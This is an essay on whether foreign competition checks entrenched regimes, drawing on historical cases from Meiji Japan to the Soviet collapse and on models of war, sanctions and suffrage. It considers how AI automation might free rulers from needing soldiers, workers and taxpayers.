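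Historians have traditionally stressed a different explanation, that Japan's leaders were eager to learn from the West and China's were not. Koyama and his co-authors reply that ordinary Japanese resisted reform too, and that the leaders' attitudes partly reflected the problems they faced. They also acknowledge that Japan's new leaders shared a samurai background, while in China mistrust was growing between the Manchu court and the Han Chinese majority. Comparing two countries cannot show how much each of these differences mattered.

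The Taiping Rebellion, a peasant uprising that spread across southern China from 1850 to 1864, is a harder problem for the theory. It forced the Qing court to let provincial leaders raise their own armies and taxes, and Japan had no comparable rebellion in those years. Much of the decentralization that the theory attributes to foreign threats therefore had a domestic cause.

In Japan, foreign pressure helped end the shogunate within fifteen years. But the shogunate was not entrenched, because several of its lords had armies strong enough to overthrow it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the historian Philip Curtin's view that the war between the two sides was a contest between similar military oligarchies, and that either would probably have followed similar policies. The winners later adopted a constitution on the Prussian model, which largely reserved the upper house for the elite and gave the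 military sweeping powers.

The Qing dynasty is stronger evidence that foreign pressure can end an entrenched regime, because the dynasty had survived one of the largest rebellions in history. Its late reforms included elected provincial assemblies. After soldiers mutinied in Wuchang in 1911, the assemblies helped bring down the dynasty by declaring their provinces independent. This is close to what the political replacement effect predicts, because the court had created institutions that its opponents could use. But within a few years, provincial warlords were fighting one another for control of the country.

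### Prussia, Russia and the Ottoman Empire

Napoleon's army crushed Prussia's in 1806. The Prussian government responded by abolishing serfdom on paper, opening the officer corps to commoners and preparing for a mass army of conscripts. Most small peasants had to wait until the 1850s and 1860s for emancipation. The king promised a constitution in 1815 but never granted one. The reforms mainly strengthened the regime's army. Prussia was fighting Napoleon again by 1813, and its monarchy lasted until 1918. The French themselves abolished many of the old institutions in the parts of Germany they occupied.

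Russia's reforms went further. Tsar Nicholas I had held back industry and railways, fearing that factories would concentrate discontented workers in the cities and that trains would help them move around. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 persuaded his successor, Alexander II, that holding back development was dangerous. Alexander freed the serfs, set up Western-style courts, created elected local councils and built railways on a large scale. The reforms strengthened the economy and loosened the regime's control a little, but Alexander kept his autocratic powers.

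The old elite's fears turned out to be reasonable. Industrial workers played a large part in the 1905 revolution, which forced Nicholas II to accept an elected parliament, and in the 1917 revolution, which ended the monarchy. But both revolutions came during wars that were going badly for Russia, so it is hard to say how much the earlier reforms contributed. If the reforms did help to end the regime, they took about sixty years to do so.

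It is also unclear how far fear of foreign rivals drove the Russian reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson note that defeat in the Crimean War probably also weakened the monarchy at home, which could have encouraged reform by itself. In Austria, the turn towards industry followed the domestic revolution of 1848. Rulers can evidently modernize because they fear their own people, and that fear would disappear if AI made revolt hopeless.

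In 1839, after an Egyptian army had repeatedly beaten theirs, the Ottoman sultans began the Tanzimat, a programme to reorganize the army, taxes, courts and schools. It led to a constitution in 1876, but Sultan Abdulhamid II suspended parliament two years later. He ruled as an autocrat for the next thirty years, using the telegraph lines and larger bureaucracy that the reformers had built. In 1908 army officers, many of whom had trained in the reformers' new military schools, forced him to restore the constitution, and they removed him the following year.

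Most attempts at defensive modernization were less successful than Japan's. *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, by the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014), describes almost a century of "fitful reform" in the Ottoman Empire and mentions other self-conscious modernizers in Egypt and Iran. Of the countries it discusses, only Japan transformed its institutions and achieved sustained growth. Anyone who looks only at Japan will overestimate how often foreign pressure produces thorough reform.

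In both Russia and the Ottoman Empire, modernization threatened the regime by creating groups that the regime depended on. Factories needed workers, and modern armies needed educated officers. A ruler who could replace both with machines would have much less to fear from modernizing.

### Military rivalry and schooling

Schooling is a good test of these ideas because educated people make better workers and soldiers but, as Acemoglu and Robinson point out, may also find it easier to organize against the government. If foreign threats push rulers to reform, countries with dangerous rivals should invest more in education.

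In *Education and military rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) studied European countries over the last 150 years and a much larger set of countries since the Second World War. They found that military threats were associated with higher investment in education. Democratic institutions were associated with lower investment, but democracies increased it more than autocracies did when a threat appeared.

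The estimates show that military rivalry and education spending tend to occur together, which does not prove that rivalry caused the spending. An ambitious government might build schools and also pick fights with its neighbours. To address this, the working paper *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Persson and Rouzet 2012) used rivalry in a country's immediate neighbourhood and commodity prices as indirect measures of danger. The relationship held with both.

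Both measures have weaknesses. Neighbouring countries often copy each other's schools, so a tense region might expand education for reasons unrelated to the tension. Commodity prices affect how much money a government has for teachers as well as for weapons. The neighbourhood measure seems more convincing, since a government has little control over quarrels between other states.

Even if rivalry does cause governments to build schools, this is only weak evidence that it checks entrenched regimes. Autocracies responded less to rivalry, and they are where such a check would matter most. Schools can also strengthen a regime by teaching obedience, as Japan's did before the Second World War. Enrolment figures don't show whether a literate population eventually demands more freedom.

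### The Soviet Union

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the most important case for the argument and the hardest to interpret. The Communist Party had ruled for about seventy years. It controlled the army, the police, the press and almost every job, and by the early 1980s the KGB had broken up most of the small dissident movement. Few regimes have looked more entrenched. Yet the party lost power in 1991 without a foreign invasion, after reforms its own leader had begun.

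The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the Soviet retreat from the Cold War mainly by relative decline. The Soviet economy grew quickly in the 1950s but was barely growing by the early 1980s. The country was trying to match a much richer alliance and, by Western estimates, spent around 15% of its output on defence, more than twice the American share. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, warned publicly that new American technology was changing conventional warfare. On this account, almost any Soviet leader would soon have had to cut the country's commitments abroad.

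Mikhail Gorbachev's first policies fit this explanation well. After he became party leader in March 1985, he called for faster growth, invested heavily in machinery and tried to improve discipline at work, which was ordinary defensive modernization. The later arms agreements and troop cuts also make sense as ways to save money. Many conservatives in the party and the army at first accepted that something had to change.

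Relative decline explains less of what Gorbachev did at home. Between 1987 and 1990 he relaxed censorship, held elections in which many party officials lost, and gave up the party's legal monopoly on power. He could have reduced military spending without doing any of this. The country's nuclear weapons also made invasion very unlikely, so a poorer Soviet Union could have survived for many years. In the terms of the worked example, the risk of defeat was low and an ordinary ruler would have blocked political reform.

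Accounts that stress ideas fill part of this gap. Gorbachev came to believe that socialism needed open debate and some real elections, and he was unusually unwilling to use force. Other leaders under similar pressure have chosen differently. China's leaders opened their economy but sent troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, and North Korea's rulers kept control through a famine in the 1990s. If one of Gorbachev's more conservative rivals had become leader in 1985, the party might well have kept power much longer.

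But these ideas came partly from abroad. Gorbachev had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he took power, and his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had spent ten years as ambassador in Ottawa. Both men knew how far Soviet life lagged behind life in the West, which fits Caplan's argument on Econlib about demoralized successors.

The final breakup also had internal causes. Oil prices fell sharply in 1986, and the government covered growing deficits by printing money. Once people could speak and vote more freely, nationalists in the Baltic republics, Ukraine and elsewhere demanded independence. Many leaders in Russia did too, and Boris Yeltsin built a rival centre of power there. In August 1991 hardliners attempted a coup, which failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

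The explanations are compatible if each is applied to a different outcome. Foreign competition is probably the main reason Soviet leaders wanted economic reform and a cheaper foreign policy. It made political reform more likely but did not force it, and Gorbachev's own beliefs seem to have mattered more. The breakup of the Soviet Union depended mostly on what people inside it did with their new freedom. The communist governments in Eastern Europe, including East Germany's, fell in 1989 once it was clear that Soviet troops would not save them, and this too depended mostly on what people in those countries did with their new freedom.

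On this reading, outside pressure helped to end an entrenched regime, as the argument's first premise claims, but only under several conditions that AI might remove. Leonid Brezhnev presided over much of the same decline and changed little. Gorbachev got his chance because three elderly leaders died in less than two and a half years. He then needed officials who would carry out his reforms and voters who would use them. The hardliners needed soldiers who would shoot. A regime with an ageless leader and obedient machines could fall just as far behind its rivals without reforming or losing power.

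Gorbachev also seems to have badly underestimated the danger of his reforms. He meant them to strengthen the party's rule, and he might have stopped much earlier if he had known they would end it. Later autocrats can learn from his example. China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely, and Xi Jinping has repeatedly warned his party not to repeat it. They still import and develop new technology but refuse the political opening that Gorbachev attempted.

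## Foreign threats that strengthen rulers

The Soviet regime, which lost power after years of economic decline, had survived a much worse crisis half a century earlier. When Germany invaded in June 1941, whole divisions of the Red Army lost contact with their commanders. Stalin was largely to blame, since he had ignored warnings of the attack and ordered the dismantling of border fortifications. Several days into the invasion he retreated to his country house. By one account, when a few members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, came to see him, he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They kept him as leader.

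In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way (2022) use this episode to introduce the claim that early wars make revolutionary dictatorships unusually hard to remove. If they are right, foreign rivals can help entrench a regime as well as end one.

A foreign threat can help rulers by uniting the elite around them. Insiders who expect to lose everything if the enemy wins have good reason to support a leader they dislike. Leon Trotsky, a hero of the Russian civil war, despised Stalin and might have beaten him in the 1920s. He pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group instead, partly because he feared the Western powers. Zambia's ruling party faced no comparable enemy in 1991, and its members deserted it once the economy failed and protests grew.

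A threat also justifies larger armies and police forces, which rulers can use at home once the danger has passed. Fear of an American-backed invasion led Fidel Castro's government to expand Cuba's army from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000.

Finally, a threat lets rulers treat opponents as foreign agents. During the Russian civil war, British, French, Japanese and American forces backed the Bolsheviks' enemies. The Bolsheviks used the war to destroy the rival socialist parties too.

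These effects don't have to occur together. A regime that relied on obedient machines would hardly need a united elite, but a foreign enemy could still give it a reason to build the machines.

### Garrison states and disputed borders

The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) gave an early version of the argument in *The Garrison State*. He imagined a world in which "specialists on violence" had become the most powerful group in society. Bombing had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so rulers would have to organise everyone for war and keep up morale. He expected them to suppress rival parties, replace elections with plebiscites and monopolise public opinion. They would use war scares to persuade people to consume less. A scare that never led to fighting would eventually stop working, and the rulers might then want a real war.

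Lasswell also saw forces that would work against this trend. Senior officers might prefer ceremonies to wars, because a war could force them to accept more equal incomes. Scientists and engineers would keep proposing improvements, which would make the state less rigid than ancient military states. He presented all this as a possible future and did not test it.

Douglas Gibler's book *The Territorial Peace* (2012) makes a narrower claim, about threats to a country's land. Most people care intensely about losing their homes to a neighbour. Defending a land border takes a large army, which can also suppress dissent. Opponents go quiet or rally to the leader, who uses the lack of opposition to expand the executive's powers permanently. These powers could entrench the leader's rule because they remain after the brief surge of patriotism has passed.

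In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler apply the same reasoning to democracies that revert to autocracy. They argue that even a latent threat to territory strengthens the leader and weakens democratic institutions. India is an exception, having stayed democratic for most of its history despite hostile states on its borders.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A leader with a large army and no effective opposition may start more territorial disputes, so centralised rule could cause the threat. Looking at latent threats as well as open wars reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a government that covets its neighbour's territory creates latent threats too.

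### Revolutionary regimes hardened by war

Levitsky and Way study regimes that came from social revolutions, in which a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime, the state collapsed, and the new rulers quickly tried to remake society. This definition excludes military coups and the Nazis, who took power through existing institutions. They searched 355 autocracies since 1900 and, separately, 219 autocratic leaders who held power for less than a year, and found only twenty revolutionary regimes.

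*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, analyses authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. On average, revolutionary regimes lasted nearly three times as long as others and were barely a fifth as likely to break down in any given year. About 71% survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the rest. The association held after the researchers controlled for economic development, growth, oil wealth and type of autocracy.

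The 71% figure seems to exclude Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, where revolutionary governments fell within months. The dates in Levitsky and Way's list give 71% without those two and just under two-thirds with them. The figure for other autocracies presumably also excludes governments that short-lived, so the comparison is probably still fair.

Most of these regimes began weak. The Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the major cities in October 1917, and Iran's revolutionaries had only a disorganised militia in 1979. Both then adopted radical policies that made powerful enemies at home and abroad. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war.

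Foreign enemies helped to defeat four revolutionary governments, in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia and, in 2001, Afghanistan. All four were small states exposed to intervention, though Levitsky and Way warn that four cases are too few to generalise from. Three other governments, in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, abandoned many of their radical measures to avoid such conflicts. Soldiers later overthrew those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and Algeria went through palace coups and a civil war.

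The remaining thirteen regimes faced serious threats and survived them. Only Nicaragua's fell within forty years, and eight were still in power in 2022.

Levitsky and Way attribute this to three legacies of the early conflicts: a cohesive elite, strong and loyal security forces, and a society without independent organisations. These protect a regime against defections, coups and mass protest, which are most of the ways its own people could remove it. In Cuba, no senior party leaders defected even after Soviet aid ended and the economy collapsed. Stalin purged 90% of his top officers in 1937 and 1938, but the army did not move against him.

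War does not strengthen every ruler. Revolutionaries build new armies under commanders who are often party leaders. But most dictators inherit an army with its own loyalties, and expanding it can make it more dangerous to them. Kwame Nkrumah tried to introduce political commissars into Ghana's existing army, and the officers' resentment contributed to the coup that removed him in 1966.

The effect of war is also hard to separate from that of revolution, because nearly all the revolutionary regimes faced a war. The three that moderated their policies also lacked a shared ideology, so strong beliefs might explain both why some governments provoked their neighbours and why their officials stayed loyal. Levitsky and Way judge an elite's cohesion by whether officials defect in a crisis, which is close to the outcome they want to explain.

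They reply to a related objection, that some earlier condition might cause both revolution and durability. They point out that revolutions happen where states are collapsing, and a collapsing state is a bad foundation for a lasting regime. This is a good defence of the claim that revolution matters, but weaker support for the claim that war does. Eritrea and Rwanda provide some evidence for the claim about war, since both regimes began after the Cold War, faced weaker foreign threats, and seem to have less cohesive elites.

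The protection also fades. Elite unity weakens first, as the threat recedes and the founders die. Later officers are also less willing to shoot at crowds, because they have less experience of violence and weaker commitments. In the Soviet Union, violent repression of protests fell sharply in the mid-1960s, after the founding generation was gone. Surveillance and party control of the army last much longer.

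If machines took over the work of repression, a regime would no longer depend on new generations of officers, who might be less willing to use force. It could then keep the coercive power it built during a war long after the enemy was gone.

### Sanctions

Sanctions are a milder threat than invasion, and governments use them far more often. *Foreign Pressure and the Politics of Autocratic Survival* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2015) examines how sanctions and other foreign tools affect different kinds of autocracy. Budra (2016), in a review of the same title, reports that the effects are all limited and vary by regime. Economic sanctions do most to destabilize personalist regimes, which depend on handing out money and jobs. Party regimes are more vulnerable to conditions on foreign aid. Military regimes are more vulnerable to publicity about human rights abuses, because they often rule countries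 with a democratic past.

Sanctions can also leave a dictator's subjects poorer and less free for as long as he stays in power. With less money to buy support, he has to rely more on repression.

*Autocracies and Economic Sanctions* finds that single-party and military regimes give in to the demands behind sanctions less readily than democracies do, while personalist regimes are probably about as likely to give in as democracies. This resembles Escribà-Folch and Wright's result, but conceding is different from losing power. A dictator who gives way on a trade dispute or a weapons programme may get the sanctions lifted and rule for longer. Neither finding applies to every regime of a given type, and some regimes have foreign patrons who help them evade sanctions.

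Governments increasingly freeze the assets of named officials and ban them from travelling, hoping they will desert the ruler. Game theorists have recently modelled how he might respond. He needs security chiefs powerful enough to put down an uprising, but powerful chiefs can also overthrow him. Sanctions make serving him less attractive, so a coup becomes more tempting.

A numerical example shows how much depends on loyalty. Suppose the regime's chance of surviving an uprising rises linearly from 40% if the security chiefs have no power to 90% if they have full power. A coup's chance of success equals the share of full power the chiefs hold, and they value a successful coup 1.5 times as much as serving a regime that survives. Without sanctions, the ruler can give the chiefs up to 40% of full power before disloyal chiefs would prefer a coup. At that limit, his chance of surviving an uprising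 is 60%.

Now suppose sanctions remove 30% of the value of serving him. The most power he can safely give the chiefs falls to about 24%, and his chance of survival falls to about 52%. He can instead give them full power and hope they are loyal. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that they are, full power gives him only a 27% chance of survival, so he keeps them weak. If he thinks there is a 60% chance, it gives him a 54% chance of survival, so he gives them full power.

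The sanctions endanger the ruler whether or not he trusts his security chiefs. An uprising has a better chance if he distrusts them, because he then weakens his own security forces. If he trusts the chiefs, he strengthens them instead, and an uprising has only a 10% chance of success if they are loyal.

Venezuela and Eritrea fit this pattern. Under sanctions, Venezuela's distrustful leadership demoted prominent insiders and faced defections and mass protests. Eritrea's rulers shared power with an elite that observers generally consider loyal, and faced a failed coup attempt but no large uprising. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the countries differ in many other ways.

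### What decides the direction

A threat may strengthen a ruler only if he controls the news of his failures. Lasswell expected garrison states to monopolise public opinion, but he offered no test of how much this would matter. Censorship cannot explain why the Politburo kept Stalin in 1941, because its members knew how badly the war was going.

Argentina's experience in 1982 suggests that control of the news mostly delays the damage a failed war does to a regime, because a lost war is much harder to hide than a lost battle. The military junta seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April, days after a large protest against its rule, and crowds cheered in the square where the protest had taken place. Censored newspapers and broadcasters reported successes until the Argentine garrison surrendered in June. The president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost office within days, and an elected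 government took over the following year.

Foreign threats to the regime and to the nation both seem able to strengthen rulers, though the difference might still matter. The United States aimed the Bay of Pigs invasion and its trade embargo at Castro's government, which became more secure. Border disputes threaten the nation's land, and Gibler argues that they too help leaders gain power.

The target of a threat probably has more effect on who rallies to the ruler. A threat to the country's territory can win over people who hate the government, while a threat to the regime mainly binds insiders who would fall with it. Prosecutions can strengthen that bond. Budra reports that the threat of a trial makes repression a less attractive choice at first, but makes a dictator who has already chosen it far less likely to surrender.

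The evidence best supports a third explanation, that a threat strengthens rulers when they can meet it without political or social reform. In 1941 the Soviet state already had the factories, conscripts and police it needed to fight, so Stalin could resist Germany without giving up any control. In the 1980s, by contrast, the state needed economic growth, which more police would not have produced. Tsar Alexander II likewise needed reforms to match his rivals after the Crimean War. The model of blocked reform also predicts this pattern, since a ruler has no reason to risk reform if he can protect himself by safer means.

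One weakness of the Soviet comparison is that the leaders changed along with the threat between 1941 and the 1980s, and the later ones had neither made a revolution nor won a civil war. Levitsky and Way think Soviet leaders struggled to get the armed services to suppress protests in the late 1980s partly because the founders were gone. It is also easy to conclude, once a regime has reformed, that it needed to. A proper test would classify threats before anyone knew how the rulers had responded, and none of these studies does that.

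If the explanation is right, AI could change the effect of foreign rivalry. Rulers who got both wealth and weapons from machines they owned could meet most foreign threats without loosening their control, and each new threat would give them another reason to build more of them.

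## Whether competition favours free societies once states need fewer people

Rivalry between states pushes rulers to strengthen their states, so it limits tyranny only if states are stronger when their people are freer or better treated. The second premise of the argument about outside limits refers to rivals that can outperform a bad regime, but gives no reason why the stronger rival should also be the freer one.

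A plausible explanation for why competition has favoured free societies over the past two centuries is that rulers needed millions of people to fight, pay taxes and do skilled work, and people gave more when they got something in return. That reason would no longer apply if machines did most of the fighting and working.

### Soldiers in exchange for votes

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, in *Forged Through Fire* (2016), trace the bargain from ancient Athens to the present, with governments that badly needed soldiers having to listen more to ordinary people. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire* (2017), they describe the modern democratic republic as a product of wars that took both manpower and money. A government at war therefore needed the poor, who wanted a say in politics, and the rich, who wanted secure property.

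Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, try to explain why elites sometimes gave soldiers the vote instead of simply paying them. In their model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority that serves in a conscript army. The state wins a war only if enough soldiers fight hard, which is a burden on them. If the state loses, everyone must give the enemy a fixed share of their income forever. War is fairly likely just after an earlier war and less likely once peace is established.

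The elite can offer soldiers nothing, promise to redistribute income, or promise the vote once the war is over. Soldiers fight only if they believe the promise, and they can punish a broken promise only by refusing to fight hard in the next war. A promise of redistribution is hard to believe because the elite would have to keep paying through long periods of peace, when the next war seems remote. The vote is easier to promise credibly because the elite has to grant it only once, soon after the war, when another may be close, and the poor can then set taxes themselves.

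In a simplified version with invented numbers, the chance of war is 50% in the first period after a war and 5% in each later period of peace, and the elite values each period at 90% of the one before. Let *d* be the share of income that defeat would cost. Breaking a promise just after a war then costs the elite 0.53*d* of the value of its future income, compared with 0.28*d* in settled peace. If democracy would cost the elite 20% of its income, its promise of the vote is credible once *d* reaches 38%. If soldiers would also fight for redistribution that costs the elite 15%, the promise of redistribution is credible once *d* reaches 54%.

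| Income lost in defeat | Credible promises | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38% | None | Concedes nothing |
| 38% to 54% | The vote | Extends the vote |
| Above 54% | The vote and redistribution | Redistributes, which is cheaper, and keeps power |

If soldiers would fight for redistribution costing only 8%, that promise would be credible from 29%, and the elite would never need to share power. The elite therefore extends the vote only when the threat is moderate and soldiers are expensive to satisfy. When a rival is very dangerous, the elite provides welfare but not democracy.

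Ticchi and Vindigni think this describes Germany, which had few natural borders and strong neighbours. It introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889, while a three-class voting system kept the wealthy in control of Prussia, its dominant state. Britain and the United States, which the sea protected, extended the vote instead. Britain's reform of 1918 raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. Countries in Latin America and Africa mostly fought limited wars in the twentieth century, and their elites made fewer concessions of either kind.

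The evidence is weaker than the model. Nobody measured how large each threat was before looking at what the elite conceded, so it is easy to call Britain's threat moderate in hindsight. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands are listed among the countries that adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, but all four stayed neutral. They may have feared an attack, but so did many countries that changed nothing. Ticchi and Vindigni also accept that Britain's three nineteenth-century reforms owed more to fear of revolution and quarrels within the elite than to war. The Kaiser promised equal suffrage in 1917, but Germany became a democracy only after defeat and a revolution.

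### Mass armies that served dictators

Rulers needed large numbers of soldiers for a fairly short period of history. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In years of war, the average army had about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population under arms stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, then roughly doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth.

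They attribute the rise mainly to railways. Earlier armies had to live off the land they marched through, and an army of a million would soon have starved. Armies grew by an average of about two million men after 1859, when France first used railways significantly in a war. There was no comparable jump after the French Revolution. After 1970, as missiles and guided weapons let states destroy targets from a distance, the share of the population under arms fell by about two percentage points, back to roughly its old level. This later fall is less certain, because the two world wars account for most of the rise and great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

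Mass armies do not reliably produce freedom, since many states that conscripted everyone did not become democracies. Onorato and his co-authors date universal conscription to 1813 in Prussia, 1868 in Austria, 1873 in Japan, 1874 in Russia and 1953 in communist China, and none of these was a democracy at the time. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union later sent many millions of conscripts to war.

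Some of these regimes did offer their soldiers something. In the 1940s the Chinese communists recruited peasants while taking land from landlords, which made people more equal without letting them choose their rulers. A regime can also change what its subjects want. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites who needed mass armies provided public goods and took less for themselves, but also tried to make the population more uniform through nation-building. A soldier who believes he is defending his nation may fight without being offered a vote. Dictators also used force. Soviet commanders posted units behind the front to stop soldiers from retreating.

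Democracy may still have had some military advantage. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war had a larger share of their people under arms than similar states, by about 1.3 percentage points, though their armies were not larger in absolute terms. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that dictatorships can raise large forces but often fail in long campaigns. This is at best a tendency, since the Soviet Union won a very long campaign.

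The years after 1970 fit the theory poorly. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most other rich countries followed over the next few decades. If rulers share power because they need soldiers, democracy should have retreated, but it spread to Spain, Portugal, South Korea, most of Latin America and much of Eastern Europe.

One explanation for why competition favoured democracy in the late twentieth century is that governments still needed taxpayers and skilled workers. Another is that regimes spread with the power of the states that sponsor them. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* notes that the rise of Athens spread democracy among the Greek cities, while Sparta's power spread oligarchy. Communism spread when the Soviet Union was gaining power, and democracy spread when the United States and Western Europe pulled ahead. On this view, competition favoured democracy because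 the richest and strongest countries happened to be democracies, and that could change.

*The Imperial Republic and Pax-Americana* goes further and argues that military technology has already freed the American state from having to bargain with its people. That seems premature, because Americans have kept the vote through half a century without conscription and their government still depends heavily on taxing their earnings. Losing the military bargain has evidently not been enough by itself to end an established democracy, but no large industrial state has yet been able to do without its workers as well.

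### What competition selects for

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the wider idea military-economic adaptationism. It holds that economic and military competition limits how technology and society can develop. Groups that adopt whatever gives them more wealth or force tend to conquer or outgrow groups that do not, or to be copied by them. Over time these practices spread, whether or not they make anyone's life better.

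Farming may be an example. Early farmers seem to have been shorter and less healthy than many foragers, but farming could feed more people, and therefore more fighters, on the same amount of land. Foragers often lost their land even if they preferred their own way of life.

This kind of selection is slow and imperfect. Few states have disappeared since 1945, and badly run ones can survive for generations, especially if they have nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. Much of the pressure now works through defensive modernization. The theory is therefore more useful for judging which way competition pushes states than for predicting what any one government will do.

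This implies that a ruler under pressure will spend money on schools, health and rights only as long as it strengthens his state more than other spending would. He could shift money away from people while they are still useful. Suppose a hundred units spent on schools eventually adds 150 to output, while the same amount spent on AI systems adds 300. The schools are still worth building, but a ruler who is short of money and afraid of his neighbours will buy the AI systems first.

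### How automation could end the bargain

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, points out that dictatorship was normal for most of the five thousand years since the first states, while widespread democracy is about two centuries old. He suspects that industrialisation helped democracy spread. Factory owners had less to fear from redistribution than landowners, since a factory is harder to divide than an estate, and they benefited from educated workers. They also had more to fear from strikes and urban crowds.

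Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force once nobody needed the strikers or the conscripts, and machines might put down protests more effectively than police. Most people might also live on welfare payments while a few owned nearly everything. Voters would then have more reason to demand radical redistribution, and owners would have more to lose by letting them vote. Garfinkel thinks a large decline in democracy is more likely than not, though he holds the economic theory only tentatively.

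Democracy was rare among farming societies, but this is weak evidence about automated societies, which would differ from them in almost every other way. The argument depends mostly on whether elites accepted democracy because they needed people, and the spread of democracy after 1970 shows that the need for soldiers, at least, was not essential to that acceptance.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can threaten those in power. A state that taxes its citizens' work has reason to build schools, keep the courts honest and let information flow. Oil states have less reason to, since they get their revenue from oil instead. Advanced AI could put every powerful government in a similar position. Drago and Laine add that competition between states would then stop helping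 citizens, because what made a state competitive would no longer be good for its people.

They also argue that money would buy results more easily. A rich ruler now has trouble buying good work because talent is scarce, he may not recognise it, and gifted people often care about things other than pay. If he had a capable AI system, he could run as many copies as he could afford. That would remove an old reason for rulers to make their countries attractive to talented people, and would weaken the threat of emigration.

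The outcome varies among states rich in oil or minerals. *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's enormous mineral wealth, with Norway, which shares its oil income widely. Norway was already a democracy with honest courts when it found oil. Congo has also suffered decades of war, so minerals are only part of its trouble. The Gulf monarchies are perhaps the closest comparison to states that need fewer people. They give their citizens free health care, subsidies and public jobs, partly to prevent unrest, but allow them little say in government. A ruler who no longer feared revolt would have less reason to provide these benefits.

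### Reasons the bargain might last

One reply is that free countries will build better AI. Researchers there can criticise their superiors, publish what they find and leave a bad employer. The Soviet Union lost decades of work in genetics after Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the field. Lysenko's opponents lost their jobs or went to prison.

In 1949 Stalin's officials were preparing a campaign against modern physics, similar to the one against genetics, but apparently dropped it because the country needed an atomic bomb. Military rivalry protected the few people whose knowledge mattered for weapons, but not geneticists or peasants. China's recent record of invention, which Jennifer Lind attributes to carefully limited repression, also suggests that a state can allow scientists enough freedom to be productive without allowing it to everyone. If AI systems took over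 research as well, a ruler could have them test and criticise one another's work in private.

A second reply is that dictators are badly informed. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, frightened officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Cameras, satellites and AI systems could give a ruler information that his officials dare not report, but they could also mislead him in new ways. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that armed forces have long trusted digital pictures of the world, sometimes with bad results because the data were faulty. People who fear punishment have good reason to feed a system false data, and engineers may hesitate to report its errors.

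This kind of ignorance does put a ruler at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, and Orwell thought that war forced even the worst rulers to respect some facts. But to survive a war, a ruler needs the truth about his missiles, power stations and enemies. He needs to know about a famine only if his state depends on the people going hungry.

The third reply, that states will need human work for a long time, is the strongest for the next few years. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) challenges the belief that the United States can win wars with more machines and fewer people. It argues that when two technologically equal sides fight for survival, each keeps escalating until only large numbers of humans can decide the war. The war in Ukraine fits this so far. Both sides have used enormous numbers of drones, yet Russia called up 300,000 reservists in 2022, and Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription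 age for men from 27 to 25 in 2024.

The same war shows that a state can recruit soldiers without giving anyone more political power. After the 2022 call-up proved unpopular, Russia relied heavily on large signing bonuses and on prisoners who fought in exchange for their freedom. This is close to the choice of redistribution over votes in Ticchi and Vindigni's model.

Economic automation may also be slow. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength broadly but with a delay, because much of the benefit comes through the rest of the economy. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) discusses tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but never write down, as one barrier to automation. Governments also still depend largely on people's work for revenue. Personal income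 taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The speed of this change matters a great deal. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model of AGI's effect on wages by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, people always have enough work if automation is slow enough, but wages can collapse if machines come to do every task. Slow automation would also give citizens time, while governments still needed them, to secure their rights or a share in the ownership of the machines. But the delay would not help the subjects of an entrenched regime if AGI eventually did all the work, because they would have no way to use the time.

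### What rivals would still punish

The ruler of a fully automated state would fall behind foreign rivals if he chose bad engineers, believed false reports or spent his budget on palaces, and he might then have to change course. He would have to treat well anyone he still needed, such as the people who maintained his AI systems, but supporting everyone else would mainly take money away from competing with those rivals.

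The size of that cost would depend on how rich the state became. Suppose an automated economy earns 20% a year on what it reinvests, the low end of the 20–30% growth that Transformer discusses. A state that spends 30% of its output on its people and reinvests the rest grows by 14% a year, while a rival that spends 5% grows by 19%. If their economies start out the same size, the rival's is about 2.4 times as large after twenty years, which could be enough to decide a war.

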